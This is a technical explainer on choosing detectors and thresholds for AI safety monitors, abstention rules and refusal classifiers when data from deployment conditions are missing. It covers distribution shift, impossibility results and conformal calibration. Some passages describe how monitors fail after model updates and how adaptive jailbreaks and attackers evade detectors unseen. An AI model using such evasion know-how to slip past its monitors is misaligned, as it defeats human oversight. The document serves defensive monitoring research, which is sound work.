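# Tuning AI safety mechanisms without data from the conditions they must handle

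## What is being tuned, and which data are missing

Developers add safety mechanisms to AI models to catch dangerous requests, harmful actions and unreliable answers. A monitor checks a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and raises an alarm. An abstention rule makes a system decline to answer or act, or hand the case to someone else. A refusal classifier blocks a request or response that looks harmful. Each of these mechanisms uses a detector to give every case a numerical score, and acts when the score reaches a fixed threshold. Tuning means choosing the detector and the threshold.

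Engineers ordinarily tune a mechanism on examples already labelled harmful or benign, ideally from the conditions in which it will run. Safety mechanisms often lack such examples because the product may not be out yet, its attackers may not have appeared, real misuse is rare, and someone has to read each transcript to label it. Developers therefore tune on whatever data they have, called source data, and the mechanism then runs in target conditions that may be different. Any difference that changes the distribution of scores or labels is a distribution shift.

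### Score, threshold, action

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Reflection AI built to catch people using its model Beam for hacking. The monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It computes a harm score at every token (a word or a piece of one) and raises an alarm at the first score above a threshold. The team set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of benign validation traces, which are records of whole agent sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in held-out traces, while a second language model that read the text caught 72.7% under the same limit. The false alarm limit applies to whole sessions, whereas the detection rates are measured on chunks. Because a single high-scoring token is enough to flag a session, a threshold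 that suits short sessions will tend to flag a larger share of long benign ones.

The natural score for abstention is confidence, but a model abstains when confidence is low, whereas the other mechanisms act when their scores are high. Using one minus the confidence makes the direction the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simple abstention rule as a test instruction, which tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average by answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Models also abstain without such an instruction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's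 Gemma 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 38.6%, a threshold nobody had given it.

Anthropic runs refusal classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request, such as one about building exploits, usually goes to a less capable Claude model that may answer it, instead of being refused. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback model. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. Anthropic describes these safeguards as intentionally broad and wants them to produce fewer false positives.

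### Error rates

The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases on which a mechanism acts. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases on which it does not act. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more misses.

If a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign cases and 2.5 for harmful ones, a threshold of 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%.

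Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. In the example it is 0.96. AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold, so it does not help in choosing one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a study of monitors for image classifiers, points out that a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but does not ensure that anyone can easily find it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites two more serious cases from earlier work: a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 that may not have identified the malicious content, and a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make an agent succeed less often.

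### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose a case has probability *p* of being harmful, given its score. Letting it through costs *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub> on average, where *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of a missed harmful case. Acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>, where *C*<sub>false</sub> is the cost of a false alarm. Acting is the cheaper course when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

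If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the mechanism should act on anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula and gives the example that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate. Falling back to a weaker model justifies a lower threshold than refusing outright, because it does less harm to a legitimate user.

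For abstention, the same reasoning is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases. In the version given by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of *c*, which is less than one half. The rule is to abstain whenever the probability of the likeliest answer is 1 − *c* or lower. Abstaining reduces the loss by 1 − *c* if the answer would have been wrong and increases it by *c* if the answer would have been right. Putting those two amounts into the inequality above gives Chow's rule. The test instruction is the same rule with *c* equal to 1 − *t*.

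The difficulty is that *p* has to be the probability of harm in the target conditions, and a detector's score is not that. Write π for the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, and *f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) and *f*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) for how common a score *s* is among harmful and benign cases. Bayes' theorem turns the rule into

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

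Without target data, an operator knows none of π, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub>. The base rate alone has a large effect on the best threshold. In the normal example, we assume a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one case in a hundred is harmful, the best threshold is 1.25, where the detector flags 10.6% of benign cases and catches about 90% of harmful ones. If one case in a thousand is harmful, the best threshold is 2.17, where it flags 1.5% of benign cases and catches 63% of harmful ones. A threshold of 1.645 is best at a 1% base rate only if a miss is 37 times as bad as a false alarm, and at a 0.1% base rate only if it is 372 times as bad. Someone who sets a false-alarm budget, a ceiling on the false-positive rate, therefore implicitly assumes such a ratio, even if they never calculate it.

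If only the base rate has changed, and the operator knows the new one, the classifier's probabilities can be corrected. Elkan proves the formula for this case, in which harmful cases still look like the old harmful cases and benign like the old benign. The operator multiplies the odds of harm by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old. For example, suppose a classifier trained on a set that was half harmful gives a request a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where 1% of requests are harmful, the corrected odds are 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

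Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating the probabilities, since the rule depends only on which side of the cut-off *p* falls, but their classifiers still learn this from source data.

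### How target conditions differ

The definition in *Shift Happens* (2021) covers any change in the joint distribution of features and labels, so it helps to know which part of the distribution has changed.

Sometimes the inputs change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, Google's misuse probes trained on short contexts failed to generalise to the long ones that occur in production. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift when the probability that a given input is harmful stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that this property does not in general survive when the inputs are reduced to something simpler. A score is such a reduction, so the probability of harm given the score can change even if the probability of harm given the full conversation does not.

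A change in the base rate (prior probability shift, or label shift) does not affect the distribution of scores within each class. The false-positive rate and the detection rate therefore stay the same, but the share of alarms that are genuine changes. In the normal example, 14% of alarms are genuine when one case in a hundred is harmful, and 1.6% when one in a thousand is.

The meaning of the label can also change, usually because someone rewrites the policy. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, left successive releases of the safety classifier Llama Guard out of their main comparison because its makers had changed the list of hazards between releases. This is a form of concept shift, which *Shift Happens* classes as generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between features and label has changed in an unknown way.

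Dang and colleagues call a new kind of case "novelty", meaning that its true label is not among the classifier's labels. An example is a photograph of a bedroom given to a model trained on house numbers. For a misuse classifier, novelty could be a technique that its developers had not thought of.

Adversaries are different again, since they respond to the mechanism by finding out what gets through and sending more of it. Tests on recorded attacks cannot capture this. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on Beam from the red-teaming company Gray Swan, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted flagged attacks as blocked. That estimate does not account for how attackers might have adapted once the probe caught them.

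### The same threshold after the scores move

Go back to the normal example and leave the threshold at 1.645.

| Change after tuning | AUROC | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 5.0% | 80% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.96 | 12.6% | 91% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.6% | 64% |
| Only the harmful mean falls, to 1.5 | 0.86 | 5.0% | 44% |

When every score rises by the same amount, the order of the cases does not change, so neither does AUROC. But the false-positive rate more than doubles if the threshold stays the same. Benign data from the target conditions would be enough to find the new threshold, 2.145, which restores the original false-positive rate of 5% and true-positive rate of 80%.

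The same benign data would not reveal the problem in the bottom row, because the false-positive rate is still exactly 5% even though the detector misses more than half of the harmful cases. AUROC does fall there, but computing it requires labelled harmful cases from the target conditions, which the operator lacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 would let the detector catch 80% of harmful cases again, but it would also flag 26% of benign cases.

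Shire and Kim found the uniform kind of failure, or something close to it, in real models. They trained probes on one version of a public language model, set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Detection rose from 40% to 79%, because scores had risen on harmful inputs as well as harmless ones. A later Mistral update lowered detection from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. Nine of those ten started from a base model reading raw text, as did one of the other eight, but the design cannot separate the effect of the update type from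 that of the input format.

Real updates change the spread of the benign scores as well as their mean. The false-positive rate had clearly moved in 120 measurements, taken at various layers of the models. The change in the mean alone accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in only 32 of them, while the changes in mean and spread together did so in 103.

You cannot tell from an alarm count alone which kind of shift has happened. At a 1% base rate, the detector in the example raises an alarm on 5.8% of all cases. If that rises to 13.4%, every score may have increased by 0.5, or the scoring may be unchanged and 11% of the traffic may now be harmful. The full set of scores can sometimes distinguish between such explanations, but not always. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish a changed base rate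 from covariate shift.

### Four situations

What an operator can do about any of this depends on which data from the target conditions they have.

Developers may have no data from the conditions the mechanism must handle, which is common before a first release. They can then only build a proxy validation set from source data and guesses about what is coming. Dang and colleagues treat the contents of this set as a statement of the developers' assumptions. They compare sets containing normal data alone, normal data with the threat the monitor will face, normal data with other threats, and all of these together. Developers can use a set that contains the actual threat only if they have foreseen it.

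Benign data from the target conditions are easier to get than harmful data. Staff can use a product for weeks before launch, or a developer can run stored benign prompts through a new model. The developer can then score these benign cases and set the threshold so that only 1% or 5% of them reach it. This controls the false positive rate but leaves the miss rate unknown.

Unlabelled target data, such as raw traffic, contain harmful cases, but nobody knows how many or which ones they are. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, explain that an image classifier's accuracy on such data can only be estimated, which requires a validator, a rule that ranks candidate models without target labels. They object that most papers in their field select models with an oracle, which uses the target labels and so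 is unavailable in real use. Researchers can still properly use an oracle to measure how much accuracy is lost when labels are missing. An operator can use unlabelled data to choose among detectors and, if only the base rate of harmful cases has changed, to estimate the new rate.

These situations overlap. The deployer in Shire and Kim's study has just received a new model and has no new labels. They do have the benign prompts used to set the old threshold, a stream of unlabelled traffic, and perhaps the labelled prompts from before the update, which they can score again.

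Labels arrive gradually after release, and an operator can use them to correct the threshold. Reviewers look at alarms, and users complain about wrongful blocks. Anthropic, for example, asks Fable users for such reports so it can narrow its classifiers. Few people will report that their own harmful request got through, so the labels describe false positives far better than misses unless someone also reviews a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm.

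## What must be assumed when target data are absent

Suppose a monitor's scores on benign cases are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the operator has plenty of benign data from the target conditions. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, but the detection rate depends on how harmful cases score. If their scores are also normal with variance 1, the monitor catches 95% of them when their mean is 4 and 9% when it is 1. The operator cannot learn which mean is correct from benign data, however much they collect, because benign scores are the same either way. No compromise threshold suits both possibilities either. To catch 95% of harmful cases when their mean is 1, the operator would need a threshold of −0.645, which flags 74% of benign cases.

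The detection rate can fall below 9%. If harmful cases can have any score, they may all score below the threshold, so an operator can't guarantee a detection rate above zero unless the monitor flags everything.

Unlabelled traffic is not enough to determine the detection rate. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and its scores follow N(4,1). The overall score distribution would be the same if 2% were harmful and half of those cases scored like benign ones, but the detection rate would be 48% instead of 95%. Even an operator who knew the benign and overall distributions perfectly would need an assumption or evidence from outside the data to rule this out, because harmful cases that score like benign ones change neither distribution.

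### What theorists have proved

Domain adaptation is learning from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied three assumptions that might make it work: covariate shift (labels depend on inputs in the same way in source and target), similar inputs in source and target, and a single rule with low error on both. They proved that covariate shift is not enough when combined with only one of the other two assumptions. By an earlier result, similar inputs and a good shared rule are enough together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

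The proof for similar inputs uses points on a line. The source inputs are evenly spaced and all benign, and the target inputs are the points halfway between them. With fine enough spacing, any interval contains almost the same share of each, so the two sets look alike. But no target input appears in the source data, so the data are consistent with the target inputs being all harmful or all benign. Any classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 1. So for any learner and any amount of data, there is a labelling of the target inputs on which, at least half the time, the learner does no better than a coin toss. The theorem holds for any class of rules whose VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, such as thresholds on a single score, which have a VC dimension of 1.

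The positive result comes with a bound. For any rule *h* in the class,

$$|\text{err}_{\text{target}}(h) - \text{err}_{\text{source}}(h)| \le d + \lambda.$$

Here *d* is twice the largest difference between the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs that fall in a region where two rules in the class disagree. λ is the lowest total of source and target error that a single rule achieves. An operator can estimate *d* from unlabelled samples, but λ depends on target labels. The bound is also weak when harm is rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful, catching every harmful case instead of none changes the overall error by only one percentage point, so *d* + λ must be below 0.01 before the bound guarantees any detection.

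Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating an existing classifier's accuracy on target data is, in general, no easier than finding a good classifier. Even if the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs are known perfectly, an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be calculated only under assumptions that determine the probability of each label for each target input. Those probabilities also determine the best classifier.

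Their example uses two normal distributions whose proportions change, and it is easy to put numbers to. Say the calibration set is half harmful, with benign scores following N(0,1) and harmful scores N(2,1). A threshold of 1.645 has a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 64%. In the target conditions, the scores look like nine parts N(0,1) to one part N(2,1). There are two natural explanations:

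| What stayed the same | Share of traffic that is harmful | Detection rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores within each class | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| The probability of harm at each score | 28% | 35% | 19% |

Both rows fit the source data and the target scores exactly. A method that gives the right answer for one gives the wrong answer for the other, so the operator has to choose between them on other grounds.

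A monitor built only from benign data has even less information, because it has no harmful examples from any source. It has to rely on out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those it was trained on. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when such detection can be learned in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable over a set of possible data distributions if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best rule in its class, at a rate that holds for every distribution in the set.

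Detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable across all possible worlds, except in the trivial case where the set of available rules has only one way of dividing familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. One reason is that some inputs can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. Ruling out this overlap is still not enough for the usual kinds of model. Fang and colleagues found that, for fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets that condition, but when all the familiar data belong to one class, detection is then learnable only if the set of available rules includes almost every conceivable rule. Similar theorems hold for AUROC, so placing the threshold is not the only difficulty.

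Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by allowing any rule and letting the amount of data needed vary from world to world. Detection without overlap was still impossible in general. If a share α of test inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every such world. When α is 1%, this limit is 0.99%, compared with an error of 1% for a detector that never flags anything.

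A known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does help. If every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one, and the developer knows τ, a detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough data it rejects few familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without such a gap if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap and one of them is known to be smooth enough.

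### Assumptions that restore an answer

Each of the following assumptions allows some prediction about target performance. Benign or unlabelled data can refute parts of these assumptions but cannot confirm what they imply about harmful cases.

If labels depend on inputs in the same way as before, and the source data cover everything the target conditions produce, the operator can estimate target error rates from source labels by giving more weight to source cases that are more common in target traffic. Rewriting the policy breaks the first assumption, and so can a change in something relevant that the input leaves out. For example, two people can ask for the same port scanner, one to test their own network and the other to attack someone else's. If the mix of people changes, so does the probability that the request is harmful, and the operator can detect that change only with target labels.

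Unlabelled target inputs can reveal a gap in coverage, such as long contexts when the source data had only short ones. Fine gaps are harder to see, as in the example of the interleaved points. The same long conversation is unlikely to occur twice, so assuming that identical inputs have identical labels helps little unless we also assume that similar inputs have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

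An operator who assumes that only the base rate has changed can keep the source error rates and estimate the new base rate from unlabelled traffic. A new attack technique breaks this assumption because it changes what harmful cases look like. The operator can detect some violations, because under the assumption the target scores should be a mixture of the old benign and old harmful scores. If no mixture fits, something besides the base rate has changed. A good fit is much weaker evidence that the assumption holds, since the target scores in the table fit such a mixture perfectly under both explanations. In the earlier example, where half of the harmful traffic scored like benign traffic, an operator would also find a perfect fit and conclude that 1% of traffic was harmful when the true figure was 2%.

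Sometimes an operator knows the size of the performance drop, perhaps from an earlier release or a small trial. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, rely on such knowledge when they simulate test conditions with a deliberately weakened agent, and they consider prediction impossible without any knowledge of the discrepancy. But the size of the drop isn't enough to predict the effect of a new threshold. Suppose detection has fallen from 95% to 48% at a threshold of 2.326. All harmful scores may have moved down to about N(2.28,1), or half may have stayed at N(4,1) while the rest now look benign. Lowering the threshold to 1.645 raises detection to 74% in the first case but only 52% in the second. The known drop can also go out of date, and nobody will notice without new labels.

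A developer who tunes on a proxy validation set assumes that the scores of the proxy's harmful cases are distributed like those of real harmful cases, at least near the threshold, and that the same is true of benign cases. If so, the threshold that works best on the proxy will work about as well after release. The developer can test the assumption about benign cases with benign target data. Comparing the proxy's inputs with raw traffic provides little evidence about harmful cases, because if 1% of traffic is harmful, attackers could replace every harmful input with something new and the traffic as a whole would change by at most 1%.

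Detectors trained only on safe data depend on the assumption that harmful cases are unusual and benign cases are not. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector, built from language models' internal activations. It groups safe responses into clusters and scores a new response by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 68% of unsafe responses from Ministral 8B, 46% from LLaMA3 8B and 26% from Gemma 4 26B, averaged over three kinds of unsafe behaviour. AUROC was higher on LLaMA3 than on Ministral (0.937 against 0.914), although the detector caught a smaller share of LLaMA3's unsafe responses at that false-positive rate.

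The assumption failed badly when benign cases became unusual too. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of benign text that were missing from the training data, and AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, worse than chance. An operator could detect this failure with benign target data alone, since false positives would rise. Chen and colleagues repaired it with a small number of labels. They adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data, which brought AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model.

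### Worst cases and adversaries

Theorists largely agree that these theorems describe worst cases, and that real harmful inputs rarely alternate with benign ones the way odd and even points do on a line. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real data have convenient properties, and Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

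Experiments also support this. Garg and colleagues estimate a classifier's target accuracy by setting a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the classifier's source accuracy. The share of unlabelled target cases above the same threshold is then the estimate. On image and text benchmarks with many kinds of shift, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts, but those were evidently uncommon in the benchmarks.

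This argument is good when nobody is trying to defeat the mechanism. Blurred photographs and unfamiliar dialects, for example, don't arise in response to an abstention rule, so a record of similar shifts is decent evidence about the next one. In misuse, however, the attacker chooses the case, and can move harmful scores from N(4,1) towards N(1,1) by trial and error while the benign scores stay the same.

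Chen and colleagues tested their detector against an adaptive jailbreak, which keeps modifying a harmful request until the model complies. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to LLaMA3 8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2 1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. The attack optimised only against the model's tendency to refuse and did not use the detector's score, so an attacker who also targeted the detector should do at least as well. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that their method detects new kinds of unsafe input that nobody has adapted to evade it.

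## Setting a threshold from benign data alone

An operator who has benign data from the target conditions can control the false-positive rate without assuming anything about harmful cases. They decide what counts as one alarm and how many false alarms they can accept, collect benign cases, and set the threshold so that only a small share of those cases score above it. They then adjust the threshold to account for the limited number of cases.

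### The false-alarm budget

Review capacity often determines the acceptable false-alarm rate. If each day a service handles 200,000 benign sessions and its staff can review 200 false alarms, the acceptable rate is 0.1%.

Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection usually set the threshold to reject 5% of familiar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) compared detectors at the threshold where each accepted 95% of familiar images, and *In or Out?* (2023) describes 95% as the most common choice in the field. Both report the "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate", a confusing name because familiar inputs are the positive class. The true-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs accepted, and the false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, which the operator of a monitor would call the miss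 rate.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses the same name for the opposite setting, where the threshold catches 95% of anomalies and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm. Setting that threshold requires labelled anomalies, so readers may want to check which version a paper uses before copying its numbers. The 5% budget is a convention for comparing detectors and isn't based on how much harm false alarms or missed anomalies would do. An operator who can build a stand-in validation set may want to compare the 5% threshold with one optimised on that set.

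### What counts as one alarm

The budget should apply to whatever an alarm interrupts or sends for review. For a refusal classifier, that is usually one request, and for a monitor that stops an agent, it is a whole task or session.

A monitor that checks every step of a session has many chances to raise a false alarm. Xueping Gao, in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out the effect. If each of *n* independent steps has a false-positive rate *p*, the chance of at least one alarm in a benign session is

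$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If steps are independent and *p* is 5%, the session rate is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Steps in a real session are seldom independent. The rate for ten steps would be 5% if they always raised the alarm together, and 50% if no two ever did. An operator therefore cannot work out the session rate from the step rate, however many steps they have measured.

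The remedy is to score each benign session by its highest-scoring step and choose the threshold from those scores. This accounts for any dependence between steps without modeling it, but it requires calibration sessions as long as the real ones.

Running two monitors on the same traffic causes a similar problem. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of benign prompts, then tried every pair, raising an alarm if either monitor did. The pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of benign prompts, so Karne had to raise both thresholds to bring each pair back to 1%.

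### Collecting benign cases

The calibration cases have to be independent of one another. A thousand steps taken from twenty sessions count as only twenty independent cases, and fifty rewordings of one prompt are closer to one than to fifty. The detector also must not have trained on the calibration cases, because it may give unusually low scores to benign examples it has trained on. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, split the benign data in half, training on one half and choosing the threshold on the other.

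A monitor's error rates depend heavily on which benign traffic the operator collects. Karne set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. With 10,000 prompts, chance moves the rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so almost all of this increase comes from the difference between the two groups of users. Keeping to 1% on LMSYS meant raising the thresholds, which let more harmful requests through. Of 344 harmful requests that the protected model answered when they were softly worded, the classifier WildGuard missed 177 at its WildChat threshold and 258 at its LMSYS threshold.

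Stored traffic may contain harmful cases that nobody has noticed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 supposedly benign sessions are harmful and the detector gives them the 20 highest scores. A threshold that flags the top 1% falls in the middle of this group, so the monitor will catch only about half of similar sessions, even though a lower threshold would have separated all 20 from the benign sessions. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) reports this loss of detection across nine data sets. The false-positive rate is usually below the budget, but it can exceed it if the hidden harmful cases score lower than the benign ones. Bashari, Sesia and Romano expect this mainly with adversaries or poor detectors.

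Deleting the highest scores without reading the cases makes the threshold too low, because some of those scores belong to unusual benign cases. Bashari and colleagues instead have someone label a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, such as 50, and remove only the harmful ones. This improved detection most when the budget was small and the calibration set held few harmful cases.

### Choosing the quantile

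The obvious way to keep the false-positive rate within 5% is to take the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the calibration cases. Tong and colleagues tested this rule on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 benign scores drawn from N(0,1). The true false-positive rate was below 5% in only about half of them, because a sample quantile is roughly as likely to fall below the true quantile as above it. Cross-validation did no better.

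Conformal risk control is the smaller of two corrections in common use. For a monitor, it takes the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{k+1}{m+1} \le \alpha,$$

where *m* is the number of benign calibration units, *k* is how many of them score above the threshold and α is the budget. With 1,000 units and a 1% budget, *k* can be 9, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new benign case raises an alarm only if it ranks among the top ten of all 1,001 cases. If it is equally likely to take any rank, the probability of that is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

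*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for any bounded loss that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. False alarms meet this condition because raising the threshold never adds any. A loss that combines false alarms and misses does not meet it, because that loss can go up or down as the threshold rises. The paper shows that the method can then fail by almost any amount.

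The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks polyps in medical images to miss at most 10% of the relevant pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large share of individual splits must have exceeded 10%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, object that an average is of little use to someone with a single calibration set, since an unlucky set makes the false-positive rate too high for every later case.

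The other correction limits the probability δ of drawing such a set. Let *q* be the score that exactly a share α of benign cases exceed in the target conditions. If the threshold is the (*k* + 1)th-highest calibration score, it is too low only when *k* or fewer calibration units score above *q*. The number above *q* follows a binomial distribution, so the operator chooses the largest *k* for which

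$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j} \le \delta.$$

Tong and colleagues call this the order-statistic rule. In their simulation, it kept the true rate below 5% at least 95% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 units, a 1% budget and δ at 5%, *k* is 4, because the sum is 2.9% when *k* is 4 and rises above δ, to 6.6%, when *k* is 5.

The table compares the two rules for that case. Its last row assumes that benign scores follow N(0,1) and harmful ones N(2.5,1).

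| | Conformal risk control | High-probability bound |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration false alarms permitted | 9 | 4 |
| True false-positive rate, on average | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Probability that the true rate exceeds 1% | 46% | 2.9% |
| Detection rate at the average false-positive rate | 57% | 47% |

In this example, the extra confidence lowers detection by about ten percentage points. An operator who draws a fresh calibration set every week can reasonably accept the average guarantee, because weeks above the budget and weeks below it roughly cancel out. An operator who fixes a threshold for a year relies on a single calibration set, and so has more reason to prefer the bound.

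When scores are tied, both rules stay valid if the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold, but the false-positive rate may then be well under the budget. Karne had this problem with gpt-oss-safeguard, whose scores cluster near 1. Thresholds meant to flag 5% and 10% of benign prompts flagged 4.0% and 7.2%.

Operators also like to look at several thresholds before choosing one. The order-statistic rule's guarantee holds only for a budget chosen in advance, but Bates and colleagues provide a stricter bound that holds at every threshold at once.

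They also show how to use benign data to limit the share of alarms that are false, which is often what reviewers care about. The method suits cases that can wait for review in a batch. To compute each case's *p*-value, the operator counts the calibration scores at least as high as the case's own, adds one, and divides by *m* + 1. The operator then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th-smallest *p*-value is at most *k* times the permitted share divided by the size of the batch, and flags the *k* cases with the smallest *p*-values. On average over calibration sets, the expected share of flagged cases that are benign stays within the limit.

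This can take a lot of calibration data. To flag 50 cases out of 10,000 with at most 10% of the flagged cases benign, the fiftieth-smallest *p*-value has to be 0.0005 or less, and no *p*-value can be that small with fewer than 1,999 calibration units.

### The smallest usable sample

The strictest threshold the order-statistic rule can give is the highest calibration score, with *k* equal to zero. The threshold is too low only if all *m* units score below *q*, which has probability (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

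$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the inequality changes direction when we divide. Conformal risk control needs only 1/(*m* + 1) to be at most α.

| Budget | Conformal risk control | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

With fewer units than this, no observed score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the operator has to collect more data or accept a larger budget or lower confidence. Tong and colleagues swap the minimums in two of their examples. The correct minimum is 29 for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% budget at 90% confidence.

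The minimum sample of 59 units is a poor target. The threshold is then the highest of the 59 scores, and the true false-positive rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%. On average, two thirds of the 5% budget goes unused, and the mechanism misses some cases it could have caught. A larger sample lets the operator choose a lower threshold with the same confidence.

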